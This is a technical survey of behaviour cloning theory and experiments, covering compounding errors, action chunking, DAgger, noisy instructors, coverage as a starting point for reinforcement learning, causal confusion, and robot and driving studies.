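An engineer who knew the equations could choose a suitable value of *a*. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the instructor's states are spread widely enough around the usual path. But for systems that are unstable when left alone, they prove a factor of 2^T that applies to every algorithm and every kind of policy, provided the state has enough dimensions.

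In their test on a hard stable system, the clone's error when it was run rose during training while its validation loss fell, and random actions did better than any learned policy. These are worst cases, though. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

### Action chunks and noise during collection

With *action chunking*, the clone predicts several actions from one observation and carries them all out before it looks again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially in a system that is stable when left alone.

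During a chunk, the clone cannot react wrongly to its own deviation, and the system's stability shrinks that deviation before the next observation. With long enough chunks, the total squared error of a run is at most a constant times the error on the instructor's states, regardless of the task's length. The chunk length needed grows only with the logarithm of constants that describe the system. The proof assumes that the clone's planned actions would be stable in some system, though not necessarily the real one.

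The guarantee applies only if the clone executes the whole chunk, so it doesn't cover a clone that predicts eight actions and executes only the first. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool. Executing somewhat longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, whereas training the clone to predict further ahead had a smaller and less lasting effect.

Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the cloned policy only outputs target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking failed badly on it.

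For systems that need constant feedback, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. In some demonstrations, the engineer adds random noise to the instructor's actions as the machine executes them, but records the actions the instructor intended. In the two-coordinate example, noise in u pushes x away from zero. The instructor of system 1 then adds −1.5x to u and the instructor of system 2 adds 0.875x, so the two systems' demonstrations no longer look the same.

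With noise in half the runs, the error grows at most linearly with T, provided that the system and the policies are smooth and the instructor recovers from small disturbances. The clean runs are necessary because noisy ones drift away from the normal path, and a clone trained only on them can keep an error that more data won't remove. The noise need not be tailored to the task, because it pushes the state furthest in the directions where the clone's errors would grow fastest, which makes the data most informative there.

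In HalfCheetah, a single round of noisy collection did about as well as DAgger and other methods that need repeated rounds. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones led to very poor performance. The instructors were again trained policies. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be undesirable in highly dexterous work.

### Instructors who make mistakes

Foster and colleagues compare the clone with the instructor's actual behavior, including its mistakes. An engineer may instead want the clone to do as well as the instructor would without those mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the mistakes as random noise: at each step, the instructor takes its intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks an action from a noise distribution.

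Even if the learner knows the slip rate η and the noise distribution, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − η)^T, where T is the number of steps in a run. A run has no slips with probability (1 − η)^T. If a slip leads to a part of the task where the learner can learn nothing useful from later actions, it can learn what the instructor intends near the end only from runs without slips. With a slip rate of 1 per cent, 1/(1 − η)^T is about 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

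Labels on the learner's own runs avoid this problem. The learner carries out its own actions, so a mistaken label doesn't move it to a different state, and the label at step 900 is as reliable as the one at step 1. If the intended policy is deterministic, the corresponding factor at η = 0.01 is about 1.03 for a task of any length. This factor multiplies the mismatch between learner and instructor on the learner's runs, so the learner must still make that mismatch small. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm NAIL does this in a number of rounds that grows with T² in the general case. A variant doesn't need more rounds for longer tasks and doesn't have to know the noise, but it requires a deterministic intended policy and noise that is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on a few actions.

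In *on-policy distillation*, a student language model writes an answer and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for the words in it. This often works better than supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, although Foster and colleagues' theorem gives it no general advantage. Slips by the teacher may explain why it often does better in practice.

Sriraman and colleagues trained small models to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With a reliable teacher, fine-tuning on its answers was the fastest method. They then corrupted each of the teacher's tokens (words or symbols) with probability 0.2 until the first error, and corrupted every token after it. A run of 31 tokens then had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being uncorrupted. Fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions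 with this teacher, while versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. The main difference from standard distillation was that the student always wrote its most probable token during practice instead of sampling one, which kept its own random errors out of the text.

The experimenters also tried school mathematics problems, with a teacher whose answers were so random that it solved none of them. Only one version of NAIL made any progress. It could do so because the experimenters had made the teacher random by raising its *temperature*, which flattens its probabilities but preserves their order, so its probabilities for the next word were still informative. Human mistakes may be less regular than either kind of noise.

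On-policy training can also fail. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) constructs a task in which a bad student often visits a state that a good student would handle badly but almost never reach. The good student looks worse when both are judged on the bad student's runs, so common training objectives keep the bad one. The paper's remedy is to give less weight to states that the student being judged would rarely visit.

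Liu and colleagues also prove that runs by the teacher can be as useful as runs by the student if the teacher reveals its probabilities for all actions. If it reveals only the probability of the action taken, learning from student runs can require far more data, because the student may never try the action the teacher prefers. The constants in their bounds may grow with the length of the task. The results also require a teacher that can report probabilities, which a model can do but a person generally can't.

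### Learners too simple to copy the instructor

Foster and colleagues' guarantee weakens if the policy class doesn't contain the instructor's policy. If even the best policy in the class errs at a rate of ε per step, the loss can again reach the order of RTε, which is εT² when every step can earn a point.

An instructor's policy may be complicated in ways that don't affect success. On the grid, an instructor might choose between two equally short routes by the colour of the wall. A clone must learn this habit to copy the policy, but it only needs to know which moves bring it closer to the goal to get there. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) therefore assume only that the learner can represent the instructor's *value function*, which gives the expected total reward for each action if the instructor takes over afterwards. In one family of tasks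 with irrelevant detail in the observations, a two-dimensional class of value functions is enough for every task, whereas a policy class would have to be exponentially large.

The algorithm, OVI, builds a policy one step of the task at a time from the instructor's labels, as forward training does. It repeatedly finds the value function on its list that gives the instructor's actions the largest advantage over the learner's, then makes the actions that this function rates highly more probable. Eventually no function on the list gives the instructor much of an advantage. Because the true value function is on the list, the learner's return must then be close to the instructor's, even though the learner never observes a reward. The number of labels OVI needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length and, when the total reward is fixed, with T⁵, a much steeper dependence on T than DAgger's.

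Demonstrations alone aren't enough under this assumption. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks, with a list of two value functions, in which every offline method needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. The difficulty comes from the number of states rather than the length of the task. Knowing the reward function instead of the value function isn't enough even with interaction, because the learner still doesn't know which actions lead to rewarding states.

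In four simulated control tasks, the instructor was a network with two layers of 64 neurons, and the learners had between 2 and 64 neurons per layer. The offline methods received ten demonstrations, and the interactive methods received ten rounds of labels. Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner was as large as the instructor but got worse as it shrank, whereas a simplified OVI still performed well with two neurons per layer. In a separate artificial task, OVI matched the instructor's return, but the learner's behaviour did not become more like the instructor's. That is an advantage if only the return matters, but a drawback if the engineer also wants the learner to behave like the instructor.

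### Which assumptions real tasks meet

The table compares how fast the loss can grow with T. For continuous actions, the growth is relative to the clone's error on the training distribution. In the other rows, the total reward of a run is fixed. The examples in the last column are judgements, since nobody has proved that these tasks meet the assumptions.

| Situation | Growth from ordinary demonstrations alone | Growth with a remedy | Plausible examples |
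|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions, consistent instructor, learner able to represent its policy with shared parameters | None | Not needed | Copying a deterministic game program with a large enough network |
| The same, but the instructor acts at random | None, though more data helps more slowly | Not needed | Records of people's board games, scored by win or loss |
| A separate rule for every step | Linear | Can be none with labels on the learner's runs, if mistakes are cheap to repair | Routines in which the clock determines the action; rare with neural networks |
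| Continuous actions, system stable when left alone | Up to exponential for simple clones | None with long enough action chunks | Robot arms that follow position commands |
| Continuous actions, system unstable when left alone | Up to exponential for every method | At most linear with noise during collection | Walking, balancing, flying a drone |
| Instructor makes slips that the learner should not copy | Up to exponential | None or polynomial with labels on the learner's runs | Long calculations or programs written by fallible people or models |
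| Learner cannot represent the instructor's policy | Linear for a given error rate per step; if it can represent only the values, the data needed can grow with the number of states | Polynomial with labels, if the learner can represent the values | A small model that copies a much larger one |

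## What reinforcement learning needs from a cloned start

The proofs so far measure a clone by how much less reward it earns than the instructor. A clone can do well on that measure and still be a poor start for reinforcement learning, because the starting policy must at least sometimes take the actions that a better policy needs.

### One reward after twenty steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with ten possible actions, only one of which is right. The reward, given at the end, is 1 if every action was right and 0 otherwise. A policy that acts at random succeeds on average once in 10^20 runs, which would take about three million years at a million runs per second. A clone that picks the right action 90 per cent of the time succeeds in about 12 per cent of runs (0.9^20), so its first hundred runs should include about a dozen successes to reinforce.

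A different clone might be right 99 per cent of the time at 19 of the steps but give the right action at the remaining step a probability of zero. It agrees with the instructor on 94 per cent of steps, more than the clone above, yet it never succeeds. Every run returns 0, so there is no success for RL to reinforce. If the probability at the bad step were 1 per cent, the clone would succeed about once in 120 runs, which is enough to learn from. (A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, but at one in a million, success comes only once in 1.2 million runs.)

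Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this situation with a language model that had to find paths through a graph. They tried RL methods with more frequent rewards, incentives for varied answers and better ways of crediting individual steps. None of these helped if the model never produced a correct answer at the start. Adding easier problems to the training set, without changing the RL algorithm, eventually enabled the model to solve the hard ones. A policy that never succeeds at a task can still learn it if training includes related tasks at which it sometimes succeeds.

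### Covering the instructor's actions

Wagenmaker and colleagues define a minimum requirement for a starting policy π. It has *demonstrator action coverage* with parameter γ if, for every state, step and action,

π(a | s) ≥ γ π_I(a | s)

where π_I is the instructor's policy. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.) If the instructor in the 20-step task never errs, the clone that is right 90 per cent of the time has γ = 0.9, and the clone with the gap has γ = 0.

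A policy with coverage γ may need 1/γ times as many tries as the instructor to take a particular action. If the instructor takes an action on one in ten visits to a state and γ is 0.1, the policy may take it on only one visit in a hundred. When success depends on a sequence of actions, the factors multiply. With γ = 0.5 at each of 20 steps, the policy may produce the instructor's sequence only about a millionth as often as the instructor.

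Ordinary cloning can fail this requirement because it has too little data. Suppose the instructor takes a certain action 10 per cent of the time in a state that appears ten times in the demonstrations. The probability that the action appears in none of the ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. When that happens, the table clone gives the action probability zero and never tries it.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that later practice may never make up for actions missing from the clone. Their proof uses two tasks, each with a single step and three actions. Only action 2 earns a reward of 1 in the first task, and only action 3 does in the second. Suppose the instructor takes action 1 in 96 per cent of runs and each of the others in 2 per cent. Ten demonstrations contain only action 1 with probability 0.96^10, about 0.66. A clone trained on such data always takes action 1, so its runs look the same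 in both tasks and the learner can't find out which action is rewarded. Whatever policy it settles on, its expected return is at least 0.5 below the best possible in at least one of the tasks.

The frequencies that cloning copies are correct on average over all possible data sets, so its average return is 0.02, the same as the instructor's. But about two in three data sets produce a clone that RL cannot improve by running it.

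Coverage in this sense does not guarantee fast learning. It also applies only to actions the instructor takes, and the best policy may need others.

### Adding noise where the data are thin

One remedy is to make the clone act at random now and then, which ensures that it tries every action but also disrupts steps it has already learned. If a policy that always completes the 20-step task picks a random action 5 per cent of the time, its success rate drops to 40 per cent. To keep the success rate at 99 per cent, it must act at random less than 0.06 per cent of the time, and it then tries any particular missing action only about once in 18,000 visits. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, on some tasks, any clone with uniform noise faces this kind of trade-off.

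Their own method, *posterior behavioural cloning*, adds more randomness where the demonstrations say less about the instructor. It begins by treating every possible set of action probabilities as equally likely (a uniform prior), updates this belief on the demonstrations, and averages over what remains plausible. If the demonstrations contain a state n times and an action n_a times in that state, the average, or posterior mean, is

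(n_a + 1) / (n + A)

where A is the number of actions. In the example of the action that never appeared in ten visits, with two actions to choose from, the posterior mean is 1/12. The instructor's true rate was 1/10.

The starting policy in the theorem is a mixture of the ordinary clone and this posterior mean. The posterior mean has weight 1/max(A, H, ln(HN)), where H is the horizon and N is the number of demonstrations. In the 20-step task with ten actions and 1,000 demonstrations, this weight is 1/20. If a state appears ten times in the data, an action never shown there has a posterior mean of 1/20, so the mixture takes it on average once in 400 visits. In a state where all 1,000 demonstrations show the same action, the mixture gives the other nine actions a combined probability of less than 0.05 per cent. Over 20 such steps, less than 1 per cent of runs depart from the demonstrated actions.

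The extra randomness adds little expected loss because it falls mainly on states where the clone might well have been wrong anyway. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture's expected loss relative to the instructor has an upper bound of the same order as the ordinary clone's, H²S/N up to a logarithmic factor. The mixture's coverage γ of actions the instructor rarely takes is roughly 1/(A + H).

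No method with an equally good limit on its loss can raise γ much above 1/A. Suppose one action earns the reward. The instructor nearly always takes it, but about once in 2N visits takes one particular alternative. That alternative often won't appear in N demonstrations, so the learner can't tell which action it is. To stay within the loss limit, the learner can give only a small probability to other actions, and it must divide that probability among all A − 1 candidates.

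A robot's movements are continuous, so we can't count how often the instructor chose each action. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train between 5 and 100 simple predictors of the instructor's action, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations. Where the predictors disagree, the data leave the action uncertain. They then train a diffusion policy on the demonstrations as usual, but add random noise to each recorded action in proportion to the disagreement in that state. All of this is supervised learning and needs no rewards.

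### Tests on simulated and real robots

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method on demonstrations by people. In Libero, a simulated kitchen, they trained a single policy on 16 tasks, with 25 demonstrations of each. They then ran the policy on each task and trained a critic on the successes and failures. Finally, they used best-of-N sampling, in which the policy proposed 32 actions in each state and carried out the one the critic rated highest. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

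| How they trained the starting policy | Before RL | With a critic from 1,000 runs | With a critic from 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 22.2 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Cloning with the same noise in every state | 20.9 | 43.1 | 47.6 |
| Posterior behavioural cloning | 23.5 | 55.1 | 63.4 |

Before RL, the three policies were almost equally good. After 2,000 runs, posterior cloning was 27 points ahead of ordinary cloning. Adding equal noise in every state gave an 11-point lead over ordinary cloning, so any extra variety provided much of the benefit.

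In Robomimic, another simulator, the same procedure with 2,000 runs gave higher success rates than ordinary cloning at lifting a cube (81 per cent compared with 68) and moving a can (85 per cent compared with 77). On a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, the difference was two points, within the margin of error. Posterior cloning helped more on this task with DPPO, a policy-gradient method for diffusion policies, which reached 75 per cent success in about half as many runs as with ordinary cloning.

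On a real robot arm, both clones were trained on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice runs, best-of-N sampling raised the ordinary clone from 3 successes in 20 to 5, and the posterior clone from 7 to 13. On picking up a banana, which the demonstrations didn't include, the ordinary clone went from 2 to 10 and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. With so few trials, the banana result could still be luck, and the experimenters reported the best of several settings for each method.

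One experiment tested whether the advantage came from more varied training data for the critic or from better actions for it to choose from. In the lifting task, the experimenters collected the critic's data with one clone, then used either the same clone or the other to propose actions. When the posterior clone proposed the actions, success was about 82 per cent whichever clone had collected the data. When the ordinary clone proposed them, success was 68 per cent with its own data and 29 per cent with the posterior clone's. The method therefore helped here by giving the critic better actions to choose from, and the more varied data brought no benefit.

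The number of demonstrations matters a great deal. Wagenmaker and colleagues used few demonstrations to leave room for improvement. With 50 demonstrations of the nut task, ordinary cloning was as good a starting point for reinforcement learning as posterior cloning.

The method also seems to help little in situations far from the demonstrations. *TMRL* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a simulated task in which a robot arm must move a cube, with starting positions outside the range of the training data. Before RL, neither ordinary nor posterior cloning ever succeeded, however many attempts it had, and RL then achieved almost nothing with either. Hong and colleagues explain that independent noise at each step makes the arm dither instead of trying a different movement.

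Hong and colleagues instead add noise to the policy's input. The noise obscures the exact situation, so the policy takes actions that suited similar situations in the data, and RL learns how much noise to add at each moment. Success on the cube task rose to nearly 100 per cent. However, an action that suited one situation can be unsafe in another, so they recommend a safety filter.

### Coverage of whole answers

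A language model trained to predict the next word is a clone of the people who wrote its training text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask when such a model is a good start for best-of-N sampling or RL. They compare the probabilities of whole answers instead of single actions. For an answer y to a question x, drawn from the source of the training data, their *coverage profile* is the probability that

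π_I(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ k

The profile is the share of the instructor's answers that the model gives less than about 1/k as often as the instructor does, so lower values are better. Here k is the N in "best-of-N", renamed because N already counts demonstrations. Chen and colleagues prove that if the model draws a number of answers proportional to k and keeps the best, the profile determines, up to constant factors, how far the model can fall short of the instructor.

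Suppose the engineer picks the model that best fits N demonstrations from a list of K candidates, one of which matches the instructor. With probability 1 − δ, the profile is then at most on the order of ln(K/δ)/N, regardless of answer length. The proof uses the logarithm in the cloning objective. Each training answer to which a model gives less than 1/k of the instructor's probability lowers the model's score by at least ln k relative to the instructor's policy, so a model with many such answers would score too low to be the best fit. Part of the bound shrinks as k grows.

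The usual measure of fit, by contrast, can be misleading. Engineers monitor the average log-probability of the training text, which is equivalent to tracking the average of ln(π_I/π), called the KL divergence. This average can grow in proportion to answer length, and a single demonstrated answer with probability zero under π makes it infinite. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph problem, the KL divergence grew with length, but the coverage profile didn't.

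Chen and colleagues' result sounds more reassuring than Wagenmaker and colleagues' proof, but the two are consistent because Chen and colleagues use an average that allows for a few gaps, while Wagenmaker and colleagues require coverage of every action in every state. In the example of the action that the instructor takes 10 per cent of the time and the data miss, γ is zero and the KL divergence is infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.1 because the clone still covers the other 90 per cent of what the instructor does.

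Whether a few gaps matter depends on where the reward is. Chen and colleagues assume that the training data contain good answers reasonably often. If one answer in ten is good, the loss can be up to about ten times the coverage profile. In the proof with three actions, only one answer in 50 is good, and a clone that always takes action 1 has a profile of 0.04. The same rule then limits the loss to 50 × 0.04 = 2, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

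The papers also differ in their remedies. Chen and colleagues find that with ordinary gradient training, coverage can worsen as answers get longer, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that rescaling wouldn't solve their problem, because it gives the clone no information about actions missing from the data. They also ask how much return a policy must give up for coverage, which Chen and colleagues don't consider.

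Exactly how much coverage RL requires is still an open question. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that an algorithm that seeks out informative answers can learn from little reward data even if the starting model's coverage is poor. But if an algorithm can use the model only by sampling from it, its running time must still grow as coverage gets worse. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a related guarantee for a more standard kind of RL. The final policy can compete with any other policy, but the worse the starting model covers that other policy, the more precise each update has to be.

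### Choosing when to stop cloning

More training on the same demonstrations can make a clone better and its coverage worse. In Chen and colleagues' graph problem, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage at times deteriorated. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, found a similar pattern in robots, using a measure called *pass@k*. If q is the probability of success from a given starting position, pass@k is the average over all starting positions of

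1 − (1 − q)^k

which is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. For example, one policy might always succeed from half the starting positions and never from the rest, while another succeeds half the time from each. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent. Their pass@10 is 50 and 99.9 per cent, and only the second policy gives RL successes to learn from in every position.

Sun and colleagues trained clones on simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations each and saved checkpoints during training. Late in training, pass@1 kept rising or levelled off, but pass@k for large k had already peaked and fallen. The clones became more reliable where they already did well and lost their occasional successes elsewhere. Sun and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. When they trained two policies on separate sets of demonstrations, the policies' actions first grew more alike and later diverged.

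Sun and colleagues then compared an earlier copy with the final one, choosing pairs with similar pass@1. RL reached a higher success rate from the earlier copy with the same number of practice runs. On a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block, trained on 680 human demonstrations, the earlier copy did better even without RL, by 10 per cent on single attempts and 20 per cent within five attempts. They also tested posterior cloning, which raised pass@10 but lowered pass@1 on some tasks, probably because a noisy action may no longer suit the unchanged camera image. Their own method, which generates new images and actions together, kept both measures high.

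Engineers can also improve coverage by choosing varied demonstrations. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) fine-tuned language models on solutions that follow different lines of reasoning. Before RL, these models were slightly less accurate on average than models trained on solutions that resembled one another, but after RL they solved more problems. A common kind of RL compares several answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all are right or all are wrong. The models trained on varied solutions gave a mix of right and wrong answers on more problems. *TailSFT* (2026) changes the training objective for the same purpose.

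A higher pass@k alone doesn't make one start better than another. Sun and colleagues found that much earlier copies, with a lower pass@1 but a higher pass@k, overtook the others on some tasks, but only when RL had a large budget. According to *From Prior to Pro* (2026), the kind of failure also matters. RL can efficiently correct a policy that keeps failing in the same few ways, because the same correction applies repeatedly, whereas scattered failures each need a different correction.

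## Experiments on cloned policies without reinforcement learning

Engineers ran into the lack of examples of recovering from mistakes in demonstrations two decades before Ross and Bagnell proved how fast a clone's errors can grow. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a neural network that, around 1990, steered a converted Chevrolet van by copying a human driver.

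### Shifted camera images

ALVINN took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels as input and had five hidden units and 30 outputs, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network trained on the live images, each labelled with the driver's current steering direction.

A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so these images never showed the view from near the edge or how to get back from there. Pomerleau's software therefore made 14 extra images from each real one, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and up to 6 degrees off course. It labelled each new image with the steering that would bring the displaced van back to the point the driver had been aiming for, a fixed distance ahead. For example, if the driver was going straight and the new image showed the van a metre too far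 right, the new label was a left turn. The noisy copies in *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* don't have their labels corrected in this way.

The network could also forget how to take bends during long straight stretches. To counter this, Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes keeping a store of 200 images and replacing 15 of them in each training cycle. Ten were the images for which the network already predicted the steering best. The other five were chosen at random, so that images with a momentary steering mistake by the driver would not accumulate.

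After training, ALVINN drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, on roads that included a dirt track, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway. It drove up to half a mile at a time, until it reached a dead end or a difficult junction. Pomerleau reports no runs without the extra images, so their contribution is unknown. The method also needs a simple formula for the right correction, which exists for a van on a road but not for a robot that has just knocked over a cup.

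### Karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues compared plain cloning with DAgger in two video games. In DAgger, the instructor supplies the missing labels for the states the learner reaches.

In Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space. A linear rule learned to compute the steering from the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each method ran for up to 20 rounds, with one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round. Extra laps by the instructor did not reduce how often the plain clone fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

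The instructor in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate the results of its actions. DAgger's learner got about 3,000 units on average through levels about 4,250 units long. Plain cloning did much worse and stopped improving as demonstrations accumulated. Its Mario would get stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well in advance and so never showed how to get away from a wall. DAgger's learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner then labelled those states. The learner's input included Mario's last six actions, so a habit of repeating them may have contributed to the plain clone's failure, although Ross and colleagues did not test this.

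The difference was smaller in a third test, where the learner read handwritten words one letter at a time. A learner that ignored the previous letter identified 82 per cent of letters correctly. Training with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised this to 83.6 per cent, and DAgger, which trained on the learner's own guesses, raised it to 85.5 per cent. In this task, a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, so mistakes do not compound much.

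All of these learners were linear and probably too simple to copy their instructors exactly. A person supplied the labels only in the kart game.

### People who label without being in control

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested whether DAgger keeps its advantage with more flexible learners and with ordinary people as instructors. They first used 100 random 15-by-15 grids. A computed instructor always knew the best move, and the learner slipped to a wrong square 16 per cent of the time. DAgger did better than plain cloning with a linear learner, but with decision trees up to 100 levels deep, both methods reached the instructor's level at the same rate. They also did so at the same rate when 30 per cent of the labels were random, though both needed more data.

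Ten students then taught a real robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations for the plain clone and labelled 40 runs for DAgger, in varying order. To label a run, the student watched a half-speed video of the robot and used a mouse to indicate what it should have done. The plain clones succeeded in about 60 per cent of tests and DAgger's policies in about 40 per cent.

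To find out why, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to demonstrate the task and then label videos of their own demonstrations. The correlation between the labels and the students' own control commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm. People who can do a task evidently cannot always say, moment by moment, what they would do. The corrections may also have been harder to learn, since the robot's mistakes led to states that called for reversing or sharp turns. The study was small and used one labelling interface, so it does not rule out better ways of collecting corrections.

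Laskey and colleagues also constructed a task in which DAgger can settle permanently on the wrong policy. A run has three choices between left and right, and the learner can represent only "always left" and "always right". The instructor chooses left first. Suppose that after this choice, chance still sends a quarter of runs to the right-hand side, where right is correct for both remaining choices. On the left-hand side, left is correct for both.

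If DAgger's first demonstration is one of the unlucky runs, it contains one "left" and two "rights", so the learner picks "always right". All the learner's own runs then go to the right-hand side, where they receive the same labels. This policy disagrees with the instructor once per run, whereas "always left" would disagree 0.5 times per run on average. Plain cloning finds the better policy because three quarters of the instructor's runs contain three "lefts". Starting DAgger with a few more demonstrations would make this outcome unlikely. DAgger's guarantee still holds, because it is relative only to the best policy for the states collected.

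### Copying the wrong cue

ALVINN learned to drive well in one direction on a dirt road with a ditch on its right, but it swerved from side to side in the other direction, where the ditch was on its left. Pomerleau examined the network and found that it relied mostly on the ditch and had learned only weakly what the road looked like.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain such failures with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A clone that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car, and drives better with less information.

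De Haan and colleagues added the instructor's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks, including driving a car up a hill and playing the Atari game Pong. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The demonstrations and network designs were otherwise the same, and all the clones had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. However, clones with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the validation error and the score.

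They found the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' published results on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of the two clones received the car's recent positions. Perplexity measures prediction error, and lower is better.

| Clone's input | Validation perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
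| Without recent positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network with random parts of its input hidden, so that it learns a policy for every possible choice of inputs. They then let these policies act and use the total reward of each run to choose which inputs to keep. Tens of runs were enough in the hill-climbing task and in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot hops. A few scores can therefore be enough to choose between policies that fit the demonstrations equally well. DAgger needed hundreds of labels in the hill-climbing task and tens of thousands in Hopper to do as well as a version of the method that queries the instructor. In the Atari games, rewards helped but querying the instructor did not.

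Other methods do not use rewards. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses clones that repeat the previous action, using only recorded demonstrations. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) determine which inputs to hide by varying the starting state of demonstrations. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the instructor.

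*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) argues that the problem remains unsolved, whether the cause is causal confusion or, as Spencer and colleagues hold, distribution shift. Its examples include recent robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the spoken or written instruction. Each case has so far needed its own fix or burdensome queries to the instructor. More data may not help either, because in the set-up the paper analyses, the input already contains part of the correct output, so copying that part is an exact solution however many demonstrations there are.

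Engineers can also accidentally create misleading cues. In *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*, several noisy copies of a robot's joint readings could share one clean depth image. The network could then recognise the image and ignore the readings, so the engineers blanked out the images in part of the training data.

A cloned policy can also fail when the demonstrations depended on cues it cannot observe. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tested methods after changing hidden factors that had influenced the demonstrations. All the methods that used every available observation almost never succeeded after the change. Versions that used causal analysis to select observations kept much more of their performance, although the cloning version still got considerably worse as tasks became longer and more complex.

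### Human demonstrations on robot arms

Many of these experiments used programs as instructors, but Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected demonstrations from people for the Robomimic benchmark in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations of each task by remote control. For most tasks, six operators of varying skill also gave 50 each.

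The table shows success rates in per cent for plain clones and for clones with a recurrent network, which can retain information from earlier observations. These clones received the exact positions of the objects.

| Simulated task | One operator, plain | One operator, with memory | Six operators, plain | Six operators, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move a can | 95 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
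| Fit a square nut on a rod | 79 | 84 | 53 | 78 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17 | 71 | 11 | 65 |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | 29 | 19 | – | – |

The rates are from 2021, so they are a poor guide to what robots can do now, but the comparisons are still useful. Memory helped a great deal with the hammer, but information about the past hurt performance in the driving game. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people act partly on what happened earlier, so a clone that sees only the present lacks some of the information the instructor used. A record of the past contains this information, but it also reveals the previous action, and which effect is stronger seems to depend on the task.

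Extra inputs did harm here as well. For clones given the objects' positions, adding the speed of the robot's hand, or the positions and speeds of its joints, cut the success rate by a relative 49 to 88 per cent. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect overfitting to unnecessary information. Causal confusion is another possible explanation, because the hand's current speed largely reflects the last action.

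Lower-quality demonstrations helped some learners but not others. Trained on 100 demonstrations from the two best operators, the plain clone succeeded on the nut task 59 per cent of the time. Adding 100 demonstrations from the two least experienced operators lowered its success rate to 47 per cent, but raised the rate for the clone with memory from 66 to 73 per cent. Different operators may also solve a task in different ways, and most of the clones could represent several likely movements at once. Restricting them to a single prediction cut success on the hammer task, with demonstrations from six operators, by 58 per cent in relative terms, probably because the average of two good movements can be a bad one.

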